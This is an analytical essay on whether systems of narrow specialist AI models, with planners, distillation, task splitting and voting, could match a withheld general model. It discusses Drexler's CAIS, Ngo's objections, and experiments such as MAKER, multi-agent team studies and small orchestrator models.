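The composite's generality therefore depends on whether it can order new specialists and on who makes them. Suppose a customer's composite has specialists for Python, contracts and chest scans, and a farmer asks it to identify a new crop disease from photographs. It finds no specialist close enough to the task, so it sends the developer a description and a few thousand photographs. The developer uses the photographs to distil a new specialist from the withheld general model and sends it back, and the composite can then answer the next farmer within seconds.

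The customer has never used the general model directly, but that model did the part of the work that nobody had prepared for. If the developer fills every order for a specialist, customers can get any skill the general model has, after a delay. The smaller the orders, the more this resembles ordinary access to the general model, since ordering a specialist to answer one question is a slow way of asking the general model that question.

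This is still different from releasing the general model, because the developer sees each order and can refuse it. The delay matters too, because a job that hits an unexpected gap every few minutes would be hopeless if each gap took a day to fill. So the protection would come mostly from the developer's control over orders, and much less from the narrowness of the models it sends out.

In Chollet's terms, a system shows developer-aware generalisation only if it can handle situations that neither it nor its developer has met before. He adds that this is the same as ordinary generalisation if one counts the developer as part of the system. In the crop disease example, the composite on its own has learned nothing, but the larger system that includes the developer and the withheld teacher has acquired a new skill. That larger system is as general as it was before anyone made a specialist.

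The composite might instead make its own specialists without the teacher. It could collect labelled photographs and give them to one of Drexler's metalearning services. The composite could then acquire new skills, and its generality would depend on the range of tasks the service can handle. The service may struggle with skills that a model can learn only after broad training, as in the parity experiments by Michaud and colleagues. To teach those, it might first have to train a broad model, which would replace the teacher.

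If nobody may make new specialists, the catalogue is fixed and the coverage calculation applies, with all its uncertainties. New tasks would fall outside the catalogue as the world changed, while the general model might learn many of them from an explanation and a few examples. Even if its maker stops adding to the catalogue, a customer who has a specialist's weights can fine-tune it for a related task, and a good enough coding specialist could write the program that trains a new model. Keeping the catalogue fixed would require deliberate limits on both.

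### Faculties that many tasks share

Even if a catalogue could cover everything, it might be inefficient. The AI researcher Richard Ngo observes in *Comments on CAIS* that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A lawyer and an engineer both have to read carefully, remember what they read and notice contradictions. If a thousand AI services each need these faculties, Ngo argues, it would probably be more efficient to put them in one system. It would be more efficient still if that system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. But in his view, that system would be the kind of AGI that people were worried about in the first place, rather than a service.

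Drexler's partial answer is that a shared faculty could itself be a service that many other services call. If one service learns to understand legal English, the contract checker and the court reporter can both use it. Drexler counts this as a form of transfer learning, in which training for one task helps with another. Sharing a service this way works well for faculties with clear inputs and outputs, such as arithmetic or turning speech into text. It is harder to see how a specialist would call a separate service for something like noticing that an argument doesn't make sense, because a reader does this continually and usually without being asked.

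DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a small practical example of the efficiency Ngo has in mind. Before a chatbot answers, it often has to do minor jobs such as deciding whether to search the web or writing the search query. Developers usually give these jobs to a separate small model, which must read the whole conversation again. DeepSeek moved them into the main model, which could reuse the calculations it had already made while reading (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Answers started sooner, and the engineers no longer had a second model to maintain. The small specialist was less efficient because its jobs required the same understanding of the conversation that the main model already needed.

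Developments since 2019 also favour Ngo on this point. In his 2018 talk, Drexler doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything. He asked what single reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would think of them as one task. Predicting the next word of a text turned out to be enough for at least the first two. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, argues that the report's main gap is its neglect of foundation models, which are large models that developers train broadly and then adapt to many uses. In the essay's reading, the report describes an economy where somebody trains a new model from scratch for every task, though Drexler may not have intended that.

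Foundation models do not refute the central claim of CAIS. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after the arrival of GPT-4, Drexler still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. One general model can also supply many services, but a company that builds its services this way is distributing the general model many times over, which the safety proposal was meant to avoid.

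Ngo's argument is about efficiency, so it does not show that a catalogue of separate specialists would fail. A developer that cares enough about safety could accept the inefficiency, but its competitors and customers would have a continuing reason to merge the specialists again.

### Merging specialists back into a generalist

Large AI developers now routinely train specialists and combine them into one model. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek describes making separate specialists for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent work, coding by agents, search by agents, writing and general questions. The company trained each specialist with extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, used the specialists to generate training examples, and trained a single model on those examples. That model performed slightly below the specialists in their own fields, and further reinforcement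 learning effectively closed the gap.

For its next model, DeepSeek replaced that later stage of reinforcement learning, which had covered all the fields together, with on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer to, say, a mathematics problem, and at each word the mathematics specialist supplies the probabilities it would have given. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. With N specialists, *DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss as

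$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is the i-th specialist and w_i is the weight that DeepSeek gives it. The student comes first in the divergence, the reverse of the order in ordinary distillation, so the heaviest penalties are for words that the student likes and the specialist considers very unlikely. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists to train one student.

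Other developers have adopted similar methods, including NVIDIA in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, and *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) adds Qwen3.5-Omni. These cases initially seem to support premise 2 strongly, since developers combine specialists and get a generalist.

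However, the specialists in DeepSeek's models were never narrow in the sense the safety proposal requires. They all started from the same general base model, which for DeepSeek-V4 had already been trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Of the four grades of narrowness, they fit the fine-tuned specialist, and each probably kept most of the base model's breadth. The developers were combining improvements to one general model.

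The size of those improvements is clear in an experiment by Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*. They began with one general model and trained six specialists from it, for following instructions, perception, business tasks by agents, business understanding, general reasoning and reasoning in a particular domain. They then merged the six back into the model they came from. They measured success by the share of the specialists' average gain that the merged model recovered:

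$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{\bar S_{\text{merged}} - \bar S_{\text{start}}}{\bar S_{\text{specialists}} - \bar S_{\text{start}}}$$

The merging method recovered 97.0% of the specialists' gain over the starting model, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The starting model averaged 70.10 on the tests, the specialists averaged 73.67 in their own fields, and the merged model scored 73.57. The starting model therefore had nearly all of the ability before anyone made a specialist, and merging preserved a gain of about three and a half points.

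The common starting point also makes merging much easier. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that averaging the weights of several specialists from one base model, with no further training, matched the score the base model reached after 200 rounds of distillation. This can work because the specialists are slightly altered copies of the same network. When Liang and colleagues used specialists that had drifted further from their starting point, the best way of combining weights recovered only 42.3% of the gain. Distillation also worked less well, because learning from a specialist is less effective when it and the student favour different next words. On general reasoning, the starting model and the specialist shared only 68.8% of their 32 most likely next words.

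Specialists trained from scratch would differ more than any of these. They would have different starting weights and perhaps different designs, so averaging their weights would probably produce nonsense. Distillation might still work, because it compares outputs and does not need matching weights. But the student would have to acquire the faculties that the specialists share, which it already had in these experiments.

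Merging has drawbacks even with a shared base. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", in which improving a model in one field makes it worse in another, and attributes it to conventional merging methods. A composite of separate specialists, such as Drexler's tiles, avoids this problem because adding a translator cannot damage the chest-scan reader. This advantage may help explain why developers still train specialists separately before merging them.

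When NVIDIA merged four specialists to make Nemotron 3.5 Super, some training tasks fell outside all four specialties. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA sent those tasks to a frozen copy of the student from before the merging began, so a general model covered what the specialists did not, like the floor under Drexler's tiles. The copy added no new abilities, but it kept the student from losing the ones it had.

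A customer with a catalogue of narrow specialists could do something similar. DeepSeek has published the weights of DeepSeek-V4, which it estimated at release was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. The customer could send each request to a specialist where one exists and to the open model otherwise, or distil the specialists into the open model if their outputs include enough detail. Such a system could satisfy premise 2 with only a modest catalogue, because the open model would provide the breadth and the specialists would add the withheld model's strength in the fields they cover.

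## Which tasks can be split among specialists

Specialists can finish a large job together only if someone can split it into pieces they can handle. Premise 3 of the objection is that they can work on the pieces separately, and that their combined results will be about as good as what the general model would have produced.

Some tasks meet this condition perfectly. Suppose a composite has to find the parity of sixteen bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Each of four specialists takes four bits and reports 1 if its group contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it doesn't. For 1011 0110 1000 1111, the reports are 1, 0, 1 and 0. They add up to 2, which is even, so the total number of ones must be even too. (It is ten.)

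Sixteen-bit parity can be split among specialists that each compute the parity of four bits. No specialist has to see another's bits, they can work in any order, and the planner needs only one bit from each. The split also makes the task easier to learn, because each specialist only has to learn four-bit parity. The networks that Michaud and colleagues trained only on sixteen-bit parity never learned it.

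A small change to the question can make this arrangement fail. Suppose the composite must determine whether more than half of the sixteen bits are ones, and each specialist outputs only whether more than half of its own four are. If the groups contain 4, 2, 2 and 2 ones, only one specialist outputs yes, although ten of the sixteen bits are ones. Having each specialist output its count of ones fixes the problem. Whether a task can be split therefore depends on what information the parts pass to each other, and for many tasks it is hard to know in advance what the other parts will need.

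### Tasks that come in lumps

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo gives writing the essay itself as a counterexample. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed frequently as he wrote. He doesn't see how several services could share the work of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that did all the understanding could work with another that wrote the essay. The first service would have to send the second its whole impression, and send it again whenever writing a paragraph changed it.

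Ngo accepts that an AGI might be modular inside, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules connect. Developers had already found that training a system on a whole task at once tends to work better than building it from stages designed by hand. He argues that CAIS can't drop the requirement, because if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of a human brain would count too, and the combination could be unsafe in all the usual ways.

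The partial answer in Drexler's report is that knowledge and labour fall naturally into clusters. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations at the same time because these subjects depend little on one another. A company that runs a chemical plant needs all four, but coordinating them requires only a little of what each expert knows.

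Drexler finds similar divisions in engineering design, which was also his example in 2015. In his report, one component talks to the customer, another turns informal concepts into technical specifications, and others generate and test designs. A shared library stores the results for later projects. Human engineers organise their work in much the same way. He thinks a single general system would still have to perform all these subtasks, even if they were hidden from view.

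Drexler also points to a mixture-of-experts translation network from 2017, which had thousands of subnetworks. During training, they came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning, though nobody had assigned them roles. Drexler concludes that even a task that seems indivisible can be divided. The example supports Ngo's view at least as much, because the division emerged during training and no engineer had to describe it. The subnetworks also learned together inside one network, so their success doesn't show that a developer could train such parts separately and join them afterwards.

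In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson treats the dispute between Drexler and his critics as one about how large the natural "lumps" are. A lump is a wide set of tasks that one service performs much more efficiently than several could. Hanson observes that both sides find the connections between services easier to see and control than the services' inner workings.

Economists have long studied the same question about companies as "make versus buy". A company does better to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its central decisions, or when a useful contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson says this is why most scholars today, unlike Marx, don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He expects AI systems of very wide scope to need a lot of internal structure too.

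The comparison with companies probably makes splitting look easier than it is. Companies divide labour partly because people learn slowly, which Drexler himself says makes specialised training mandatory for humans. A general model can learn chemistry and accounting together. But the point about contracts still applies, because a planner has to specify a task for a specialist, much as a company has to specify an order for a supplier. A task like "find last year's revenue in this filing" is easy to specify, but "understand Drexler's theory well enough that I can criticise it" is much harder.

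A system of combined specialists can still handle a task that can't be split if one specialist can do the whole task. Translation works this way, because the same specialist handles both the grammar and the jokes in a sentence. The difficulty comes when a task requires such a wide range of abilities that any specialist able to do it would be close to a general model. Writing an essay on an unfamiliar theory may well be such a task.

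### People who saw only one step

Before language models were good enough to test, researchers tried splitting intellectual work among people. The research organisation Ought called this idea factored cognition, and asked when a group could complete a complex task if each member had minimal context.

Ought (2020) ran an experiment with short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each evaluator saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was plausible. When evaluators saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels of argument to check, they did better than chance across a range of settings. The method caught some invalid arguments because a false claim usually needs an implausible step somewhere.

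Ought warned of methodological limitations, and the result modestly supports premise 3. The participants had ordinary general intelligence, so the experiment restricted the information they saw but not their abilities. They also received arguments that someone had already divided into steps, and checking a step is easier than finding one.

A looser exercise from the same period was less encouraging. People worked on mathematics and programming problems in short turns, each picking up where the last person had stopped. One participant recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and needing ten minutes to read it. That participant made the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The exercise was too informal to settle much, but the ten-page document illustrates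 Ngo's worry.

### How errors add up

Even when a task splits cleanly, a long chain of steps can fail because of small errors. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the job needs all of 100 steps, the chance of finishing it correctly is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Suppose that three components attempt each step independently and the composite takes the majority answer. A step now fails only if at least two of the three go wrong:

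$$P(\text{step right}) = 0.99^3 + 3(0.99)^2(0.01) \approx 0.9997, \qquad 0.9997^{100} \approx 0.97$$

Voting among three attempts at each step triples the work but raises the chance of completing all 100 steps correctly from 37% to 97%. A single model would accumulate errors in the same way over those steps, but splitting the task lets the composite check each step before the next one begins. Voting on three complete attempts would be much worse, because if each succeeds 37% of the time, at least two will be right only about 30% of the time.

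The calculation assumes that the three attempts fail independently. Suppose the error rate is still 1%, but on 0.2% of steps something in the question misleads every attempt, so the vote is unanimous and wrong. The chance of finishing all 100 steps then falls from 97% to about 80%, and more votes could not raise it above 82%.

Shared errors are especially concerning in distilled specialists. If three specialists learned from the same teacher, each may have copied the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A composite would do better to use specialists from different developers, or to check answers by other means, such as running a program to see if it works.

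### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took splitting and voting about as far as they can go in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, played the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so their 20 disks took 1,048,575. Earlier work had found that leading models usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that, their success rate fell to zero.

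MAKER makes a fresh call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns its next move and the position that results, and the next call starts from there with no memory of anything earlier. For each move, the system keeps collecting answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a single attempt is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is

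$$P(\text{move right}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four would give 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

Splitting a task into pieces that are too large can make it far more expensive. Under the same assumptions, for a million-step task and a 90% target success rate, the cost formula from Meyerson and colleagues implies that giving each call 100 moves instead of one would about double the cost. Giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would multiply the cost by roughly 11,000, because two attempts at such a long sequence would hardly ever agree.

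Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small general model from OpenAI, and required a lead of three votes. The system made no errors, so more expensive reasoning models were not needed.

In a preliminary test of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, each run twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain. Badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens were signs that the model had become confused, so MAKER discarded them. This reduced the shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

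All the components were instructed specialists, meaning the same general model with different narrow prompts, so the experiment didn't test models that lack other skills. That may not matter much here, because a tiny specialist could surely learn something as simple as moving one disk according to a stated rule.

A more serious limit is that every prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they tested only execution. They point out that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. In preliminary experiments, they had agents do the splitting as well, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split this finely, or whether finding the split would take too much computation.

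*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER within a mathematical theory of networks whose members check one another, as a large example of task splitting combined with cross-checking. MAKER fits the theory only loosely, because the theory relies on sound logical checks and MAKER relies on repeated sampling. The theory also doesn't cover general debate between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong". Much professional work is closer to debate than to a puzzle in which every move is right or wrong.

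### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked alone and the system simply put their answers together. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion between agents. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and total computation budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computation.

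| Tasks | Single agent's success | Best team's success | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line computing | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

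In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and often stopped before searching widely enough.

Splitting the Minecraft tasks among several agents created unnecessary work. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single search, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. The worst kind of team, in which agents worked alone, succeeded 70% less often than the single agent.

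Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one running memory, while a team has to compress that memory into messages, which use part of the budget and omit some information. This is a measurable version of Ngo's worry. Still, their error counts show that a good coordinator can also protect context. Single agents failed to use some earlier fact in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with a coordinator.

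They conclude that dependence between steps matters more than difficulty. By their measure, the financial and Minecraft tasks were almost equally complex, yet they had opposite results. But each move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the moves before it, and MAKER still split the puzzle perfectly, by dividing it after each move and passing on a complete record of the position. The Minecraft teams divided a three-step job by role and used much of their limited computation discussing it. With more computation and a better split, they might have done as well as the single agent, though it is hard to see what they would have gained by splitting the job.

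Kim and colleagues also propose, on weak evidence, a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The statistical term behind the rule was no longer significant once they accounted for correlation between results on the same set of tasks. On the office tasks, a single agent's success rate was well above the threshold, yet a team still did slightly better. If the rule does hold, teams will become less useful as models improve, and the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are already out of date.

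Premise 3 requires only that a team come close to a general model's performance, and the best teams did so on five of the six sets of tasks. The table slightly overstates how well teams do, because it shows the best of four arrangements, selected after the results were known. The software and command-line results also come from only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement. But a statistical model built by Kim and colleagues identified the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, so a customer could often choose a good arrangement in advance.

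The agents were again instructed specialists, with the same base models given different roles. Kim and colleagues leave teams of models with specialised training to future work. In a small test, teams that had a coordinator and mixed stronger and weaker models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. A composite of real specialists would avoid that loss only if each member was strong at its own part. It would also be less able to cope when a task went beyond those parts, because a general model in a narrow role can still detect problems outside that role.

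### Making the pieces simple enough

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for small components in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from NVIDIA. They define a small language model as one that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device to serve one person, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They argue that an agent uses only a small part of a large model's abilities, because long prompts and surrounding software confine the model to a few repetitive jobs. A small model trained for those jobs, they say, could do them more cheaply.

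Belcak and colleagues answer an objection that bears directly on premise 3. A large model may do a narrow task better because it understands language and the world better in general. Some research suggests that large models have a "semantic hub", which combines meaning from different languages and kinds of data, and that small models lack room for one. Belcak and colleagues reply that such a hub is useful for complex tasks, but that advanced agent systems break complex problems into subtasks, which can be so simple that broad, abstract understanding adds little.

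This reply works well for MAKER, since choosing one legal move takes very little understanding. But as an argument about tasks in general, it assumes what premise 3 has to establish, that complex problems break down into simple pieces. Splitting a legal dispute into simple questions requires understanding the dispute, so some of the difficulty may move from answering the questions to choosing them.

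Their method for replacing a large model bases the split on how an agent uses that model. A company first runs its agent with the large model and records the calls. It removes personal data, groups similar calls and chooses a small model for each group. It then trains each small model on its group's examples, sometimes by distillation from the large model. Their rule of thumb is that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The company repeats the process as its needs change.

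A customer might build up a catalogue of specialists in much the same way, and this should work well for tasks that recur. Each recorded call has already passed through a working system, so the customer doesn't have to guess what the subtasks are or what information they need. The method helps less with a job nobody has done before, because there are no records to group. Belcak and colleagues recommend keeping a large model available for general reasoning and open-ended conversation.

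Their small models are usually specialists fine-tuned from general models, so neither this proposal nor the experiments with language models show what happens when each component lacks the general model's other skills. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for tasks with an obvious division but largely untested for the kind of composite the objection describes.

### What makes a task splittable

A task splits well when each part can be done with little information about the others. Each parity specialist passes on one bit, and MAKER passes on the positions of 20 disks. The amount can be much larger, since one program can easily send another a million records. But someone must be able to say beforehand which information the next part will need, and that information must be something that can be written down without loss.

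A task is also easier to split if someone can judge each part without redoing the whole job. An engineer can test a component against its specification, and an accountant can check a figure against a filing. If nobody can tell whether a part is good until the whole is finished, errors pass from one part to the next. Checks are most useful when they don't share the specialists' mistakes, as when engineers test a bridge design in a physical simulation instead of giving it to another model from the same teacher.

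A task split among specialists should also have a fairly stable plan. In payroll, the result for one employee rarely changes what the system should do for the next. In scientific research, one surprising measurement can change which question is worth asking, and every specialist working on the old question would need new instructions. Specialists can still run the measurements and analyse the data, but whoever revises the question has to understand how the results bear on one another.

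Finally, the pieces should be small enough for a specialist to do reliably, but not so small that explaining the work takes longer than doing it, as happened with the diorite wall. A split that takes weeks to devise may be worthwhile for a million insurance claims, but not for one unusual lawsuit.

Many jobs have only some of these features. Programmers can write the parts of a large system separately once they agree how the parts will connect, but a fault that appears only when all the parts run together may come from anywhere in the system. To find the cause, a composite would probably need one component that could follow the problem across every specialty involved.

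## How general the planner has to be

In most composites, the planner is the component that has to follow a problem across every specialty. Premise 4 of the objection is that a planner can split a job, assign the parts and join the results without being the withheld general model or its equal. Whether that is true depends on how much the planner has to know.

### The planner's loop

Suppose a town council asks a composite why the tap water in one district has started to taste metallic, and what to do about it. The catalogue has specialists in water chemistry, pipe networks, procurement law and public notices, and none can handle the others' subjects. The planner works through a loop like this one, often more than once.

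| Step | In the water example | What the planner has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Read the goal | Realise that the council also wants to know if the water is safe | What people tend to leave unsaid |
| List subtasks | Test samples, look up the pipes, find out if the supplier changed its treatment | What can make water taste of metal |
| Choose specialists | Send the sample readings to the chemistry specialist | What each specialist does well |
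| Pass inputs | Include the date the taste began and the streets affected | Which facts bear on the question |
| Check outputs | Query a copper reading a thousand times too high | What a plausible answer looks like |
| Revise | Ask about acidity once copper turns up | How one finding changes the other questions |
| Join | Weigh advice to flush the pipes against advice to replace them | Which considerations matter more |

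To choose a specialist, the planner mostly has to match a request to a list. It can also delegate some of the checking, since a second chemistry specialist can check the first one's figures. Listing and revising the subtasks are harder to delegate. The planner could query every specialist about possible causes of a metallic taste, but it would still have to work out how the answers fit together. The chemistry specialist can report that acidic water dissolves copper, and the pipe specialist can report which streets have copper pipes, but neither has a reason to mention the other's subject.

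For a familiar job, somebody can work all this out once and write it down. If a hundred towns have already asked about metallic water, the planner can follow the same list each time. It needs broad knowledge mainly when nobody has prepared for the request.

### The dilemma

A narrow planner can divide only the kinds of job that its makers foresaw, so the combined system is limited to those kinds. Going beyond them requires a planner that can divide unfamiliar jobs. Such a planner is itself a general model, so a customer who has one already has a general model, which defeats the purpose of withholding one.

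Richard Ngo argues in *Comments on CAIS* that combining bounded modules to do well at new tasks will require "a broad understanding of the world". A translation service can train on one passage at a time, but Ngo expects that an overseer in charge of many other services would need very long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. He sums up his objections to Drexler's framework by saying that making each service more powerful makes it harder to be sure that the service is safe by itself, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that competes with a single unified agent.

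Drexler replies in his 2019 report that coordination is a service too, so a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the rest and gives the user a single interface to them. He thinks a unified general agent would need the same coordination, because it would have to contain equivalents of all the services and of the mechanisms that connect them. Even developing a new service breaks down into separate jobs, such as defining what it should do, designing it, testing it and improving it in use. Drexler thinks it safe to assume that no particular service will need every skill.

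This shows that coordination has to happen somewhere, but not that narrow parts can do it. The term "service" describes what a system is for and doesn't limit how broad its knowledge can be. If several narrow services share the planner's job, they need coordination too. A simple fixed procedure could provide it without another planner, for example by having one service propose plans, another criticise them and a third choose. But whichever service proposes plans for unfamiliar jobs still needs knowledge of what those jobs involve. Ngo guessed that Drexler would describe the overseer as a composition of bounded services, and thought the real disagreement would then be about how well such an overseer could compete.

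Drexler can accept a planner with very broad knowledge, because he thinks safety comes from holding each system to a bounded task. The dilemma is a bigger problem for the proposal to distil specialists and withhold their teacher, which depends on customers not having a general model. Drexler has also become more explicit that the planner will be general. In his essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), large models specialise in interpreting requests, tracking context and high-level reasoning, while smaller models supply depth in particular fields. He suggests that an orchestrator's ability to choose the right questions matters more than its knowledge of the answers. Developers could therefore filter its training data to limit its knowledge and give it access to selected outside sources.

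The dilemma also leaves out planners that are general but much weaker than the withheld model. A building contractor may be unable to wire a house but knows that the wiring goes in before the plaster. Premise 4 allows for a planner with this kind of broad but shallow knowledge, if it can get strong work out of the specialists.

### Scripts and planning programs

The simplest planner is a script that a programmer writes in advance. It could send every chest scan to one specialist and that specialist's findings to another that writes letters to patients. The script needs no medical knowledge, because the programmer has already chosen the steps. MAKER, the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, also followed a fixed procedure.

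A script can handle questions its author never thought of if its steps are vague enough. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested one such script, Mixture of Agents, which collects answers from a pool of models and has a randomly chosen model combine them. It scored 83% on a mathematics test but only 39% on a programming test. When every programming question went to GPT-5 instead, and a trained coordinator chose only what role GPT-5 should play, the score was about 60%. The script could attempt both subjects because every model in the pool was general. In a pool of narrow specialists, most answers to a programming question would be worthless.

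A classical planning program is more flexible. It takes a formal description of a domain, which lists the kinds of object, how they can be related, and the available actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. Given a starting state and a goal, the program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. If a package is in Paris and needs to be in London, it might find that the truck has to load the package, drive to London and unload it. The program has no information about trucks beyond what is in the description.

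Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared three of these programs with language models on 360 new tasks from eight domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. In Rovers, a logistics and resource-management domain, the classical planner solved 31 of 45 tasks and Gemini solved 16, but in Spanner Gemini solved all 45 and the classical planner solved 30. Replacing every meaningful name with a random string reduced Gemini's total to 231 and GPT-5's from 205 to 152. The classical planners' results stayed the same because those programs never use the meanings of names. They also ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

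A narrow program can therefore plan about as well as a frontier model once someone has written a formal description of the problem. The language models received the same description, so the comparison didn't test whether they could plan from an ordinary request.

A developer could use such a program in a composite by describing each specialist as an action. The chest-scan reader needs an image and produces findings, and the letter writer needs findings and produces a letter. The program could then chain hundreds of specialists to reach any goal the description can express. In the water example, though, somebody would first have to write down that acidity affects copper pipes, and by then they would have done much of the difficult thinking. These programs also plan as if every action will have its stated effect, but a specialist may return a wrong or unexpected answer. The program could plan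 again from the new situation, but only if its description can represent what happened.

### Small models that direct large ones

Several developers have trained small language models as planners. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a general model with eight billion parameters, to choose among search tools, a code interpreter and other language models. Only successful attempts received a reward, which was larger if the attempt was cheap and fast and used the tools the user preferred.

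The resulting planner, Orchestrator-8B, scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and a code interpreter. On FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it scored 76.3% to GPT-5's 74.0%. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, it scored 80.2% to GPT-5's 77.7%. However, OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, a figure Su and colleagues could not fully reproduce. Across the first two tests, Orchestrator-8B cost an average of 9.2 cents per task, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5.

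A small planner beat a frontier model at less than a third of the cost, but this is weaker support for premise 4 than it seems, because the planner mostly called general models. On an average task it made 4.9 calls to language models, of which 4.6 went to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, all of them general, and 0.3 went to models specialised in coding and mathematics. The experiment shows that a small planner can decide when an expensive general model is worth using, but it provides little evidence about whether the planner could manage without one.

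Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has trained even smaller coordinators. The one that Xu and colleagues built for TRINITY has 0.6 billion parameters, and they trained fewer than 20,000 of them. On each turn it selects one of seven models and gives it one of three roles. A Thinker plans or breaks down the problem, a Worker carries out a step, and a Verifier accepts the answer or sends it back. The coordinator never writes a plan, and the system discards any text it produces. Its decision comes from multiplying a list of 1,024 numbers, h, which represents the conversation so far, by a table of weights W:

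$$z = Wh, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{10 \times 1024}$$

Of the ten numbers in z, seven are scores for the models and three are scores for the roles. This small amount of calculation is enough because the small model already represents different kinds of question differently. A linear classifier could identify from h which of the four tests a question came from, without error.

TRINITY averaged 70.4 across those four tests, compared with 66.0 when the coordinator could use only GPT-5. On tests it had not trained for, its lead over the best single model was smaller. It scored 76.8% on graduate-level science questions, for example, compared with 75.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The coordinator is a router that acts several times, and the large general model it picks as Thinker does the planning. Removing the Thinker role lowered the average by less than two points, perhaps because general Workers can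 do much of the planning themselves.

Sakana's other coordinator, the Conductor, does write plans. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained this seven-billion-parameter model on 960 problems (*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, 2025). For each problem, it writes up to five subtasks in ordinary English, assigns a model to each, and specifies which earlier answers that model may see. It averaged 77.3% across seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, its best worker model.

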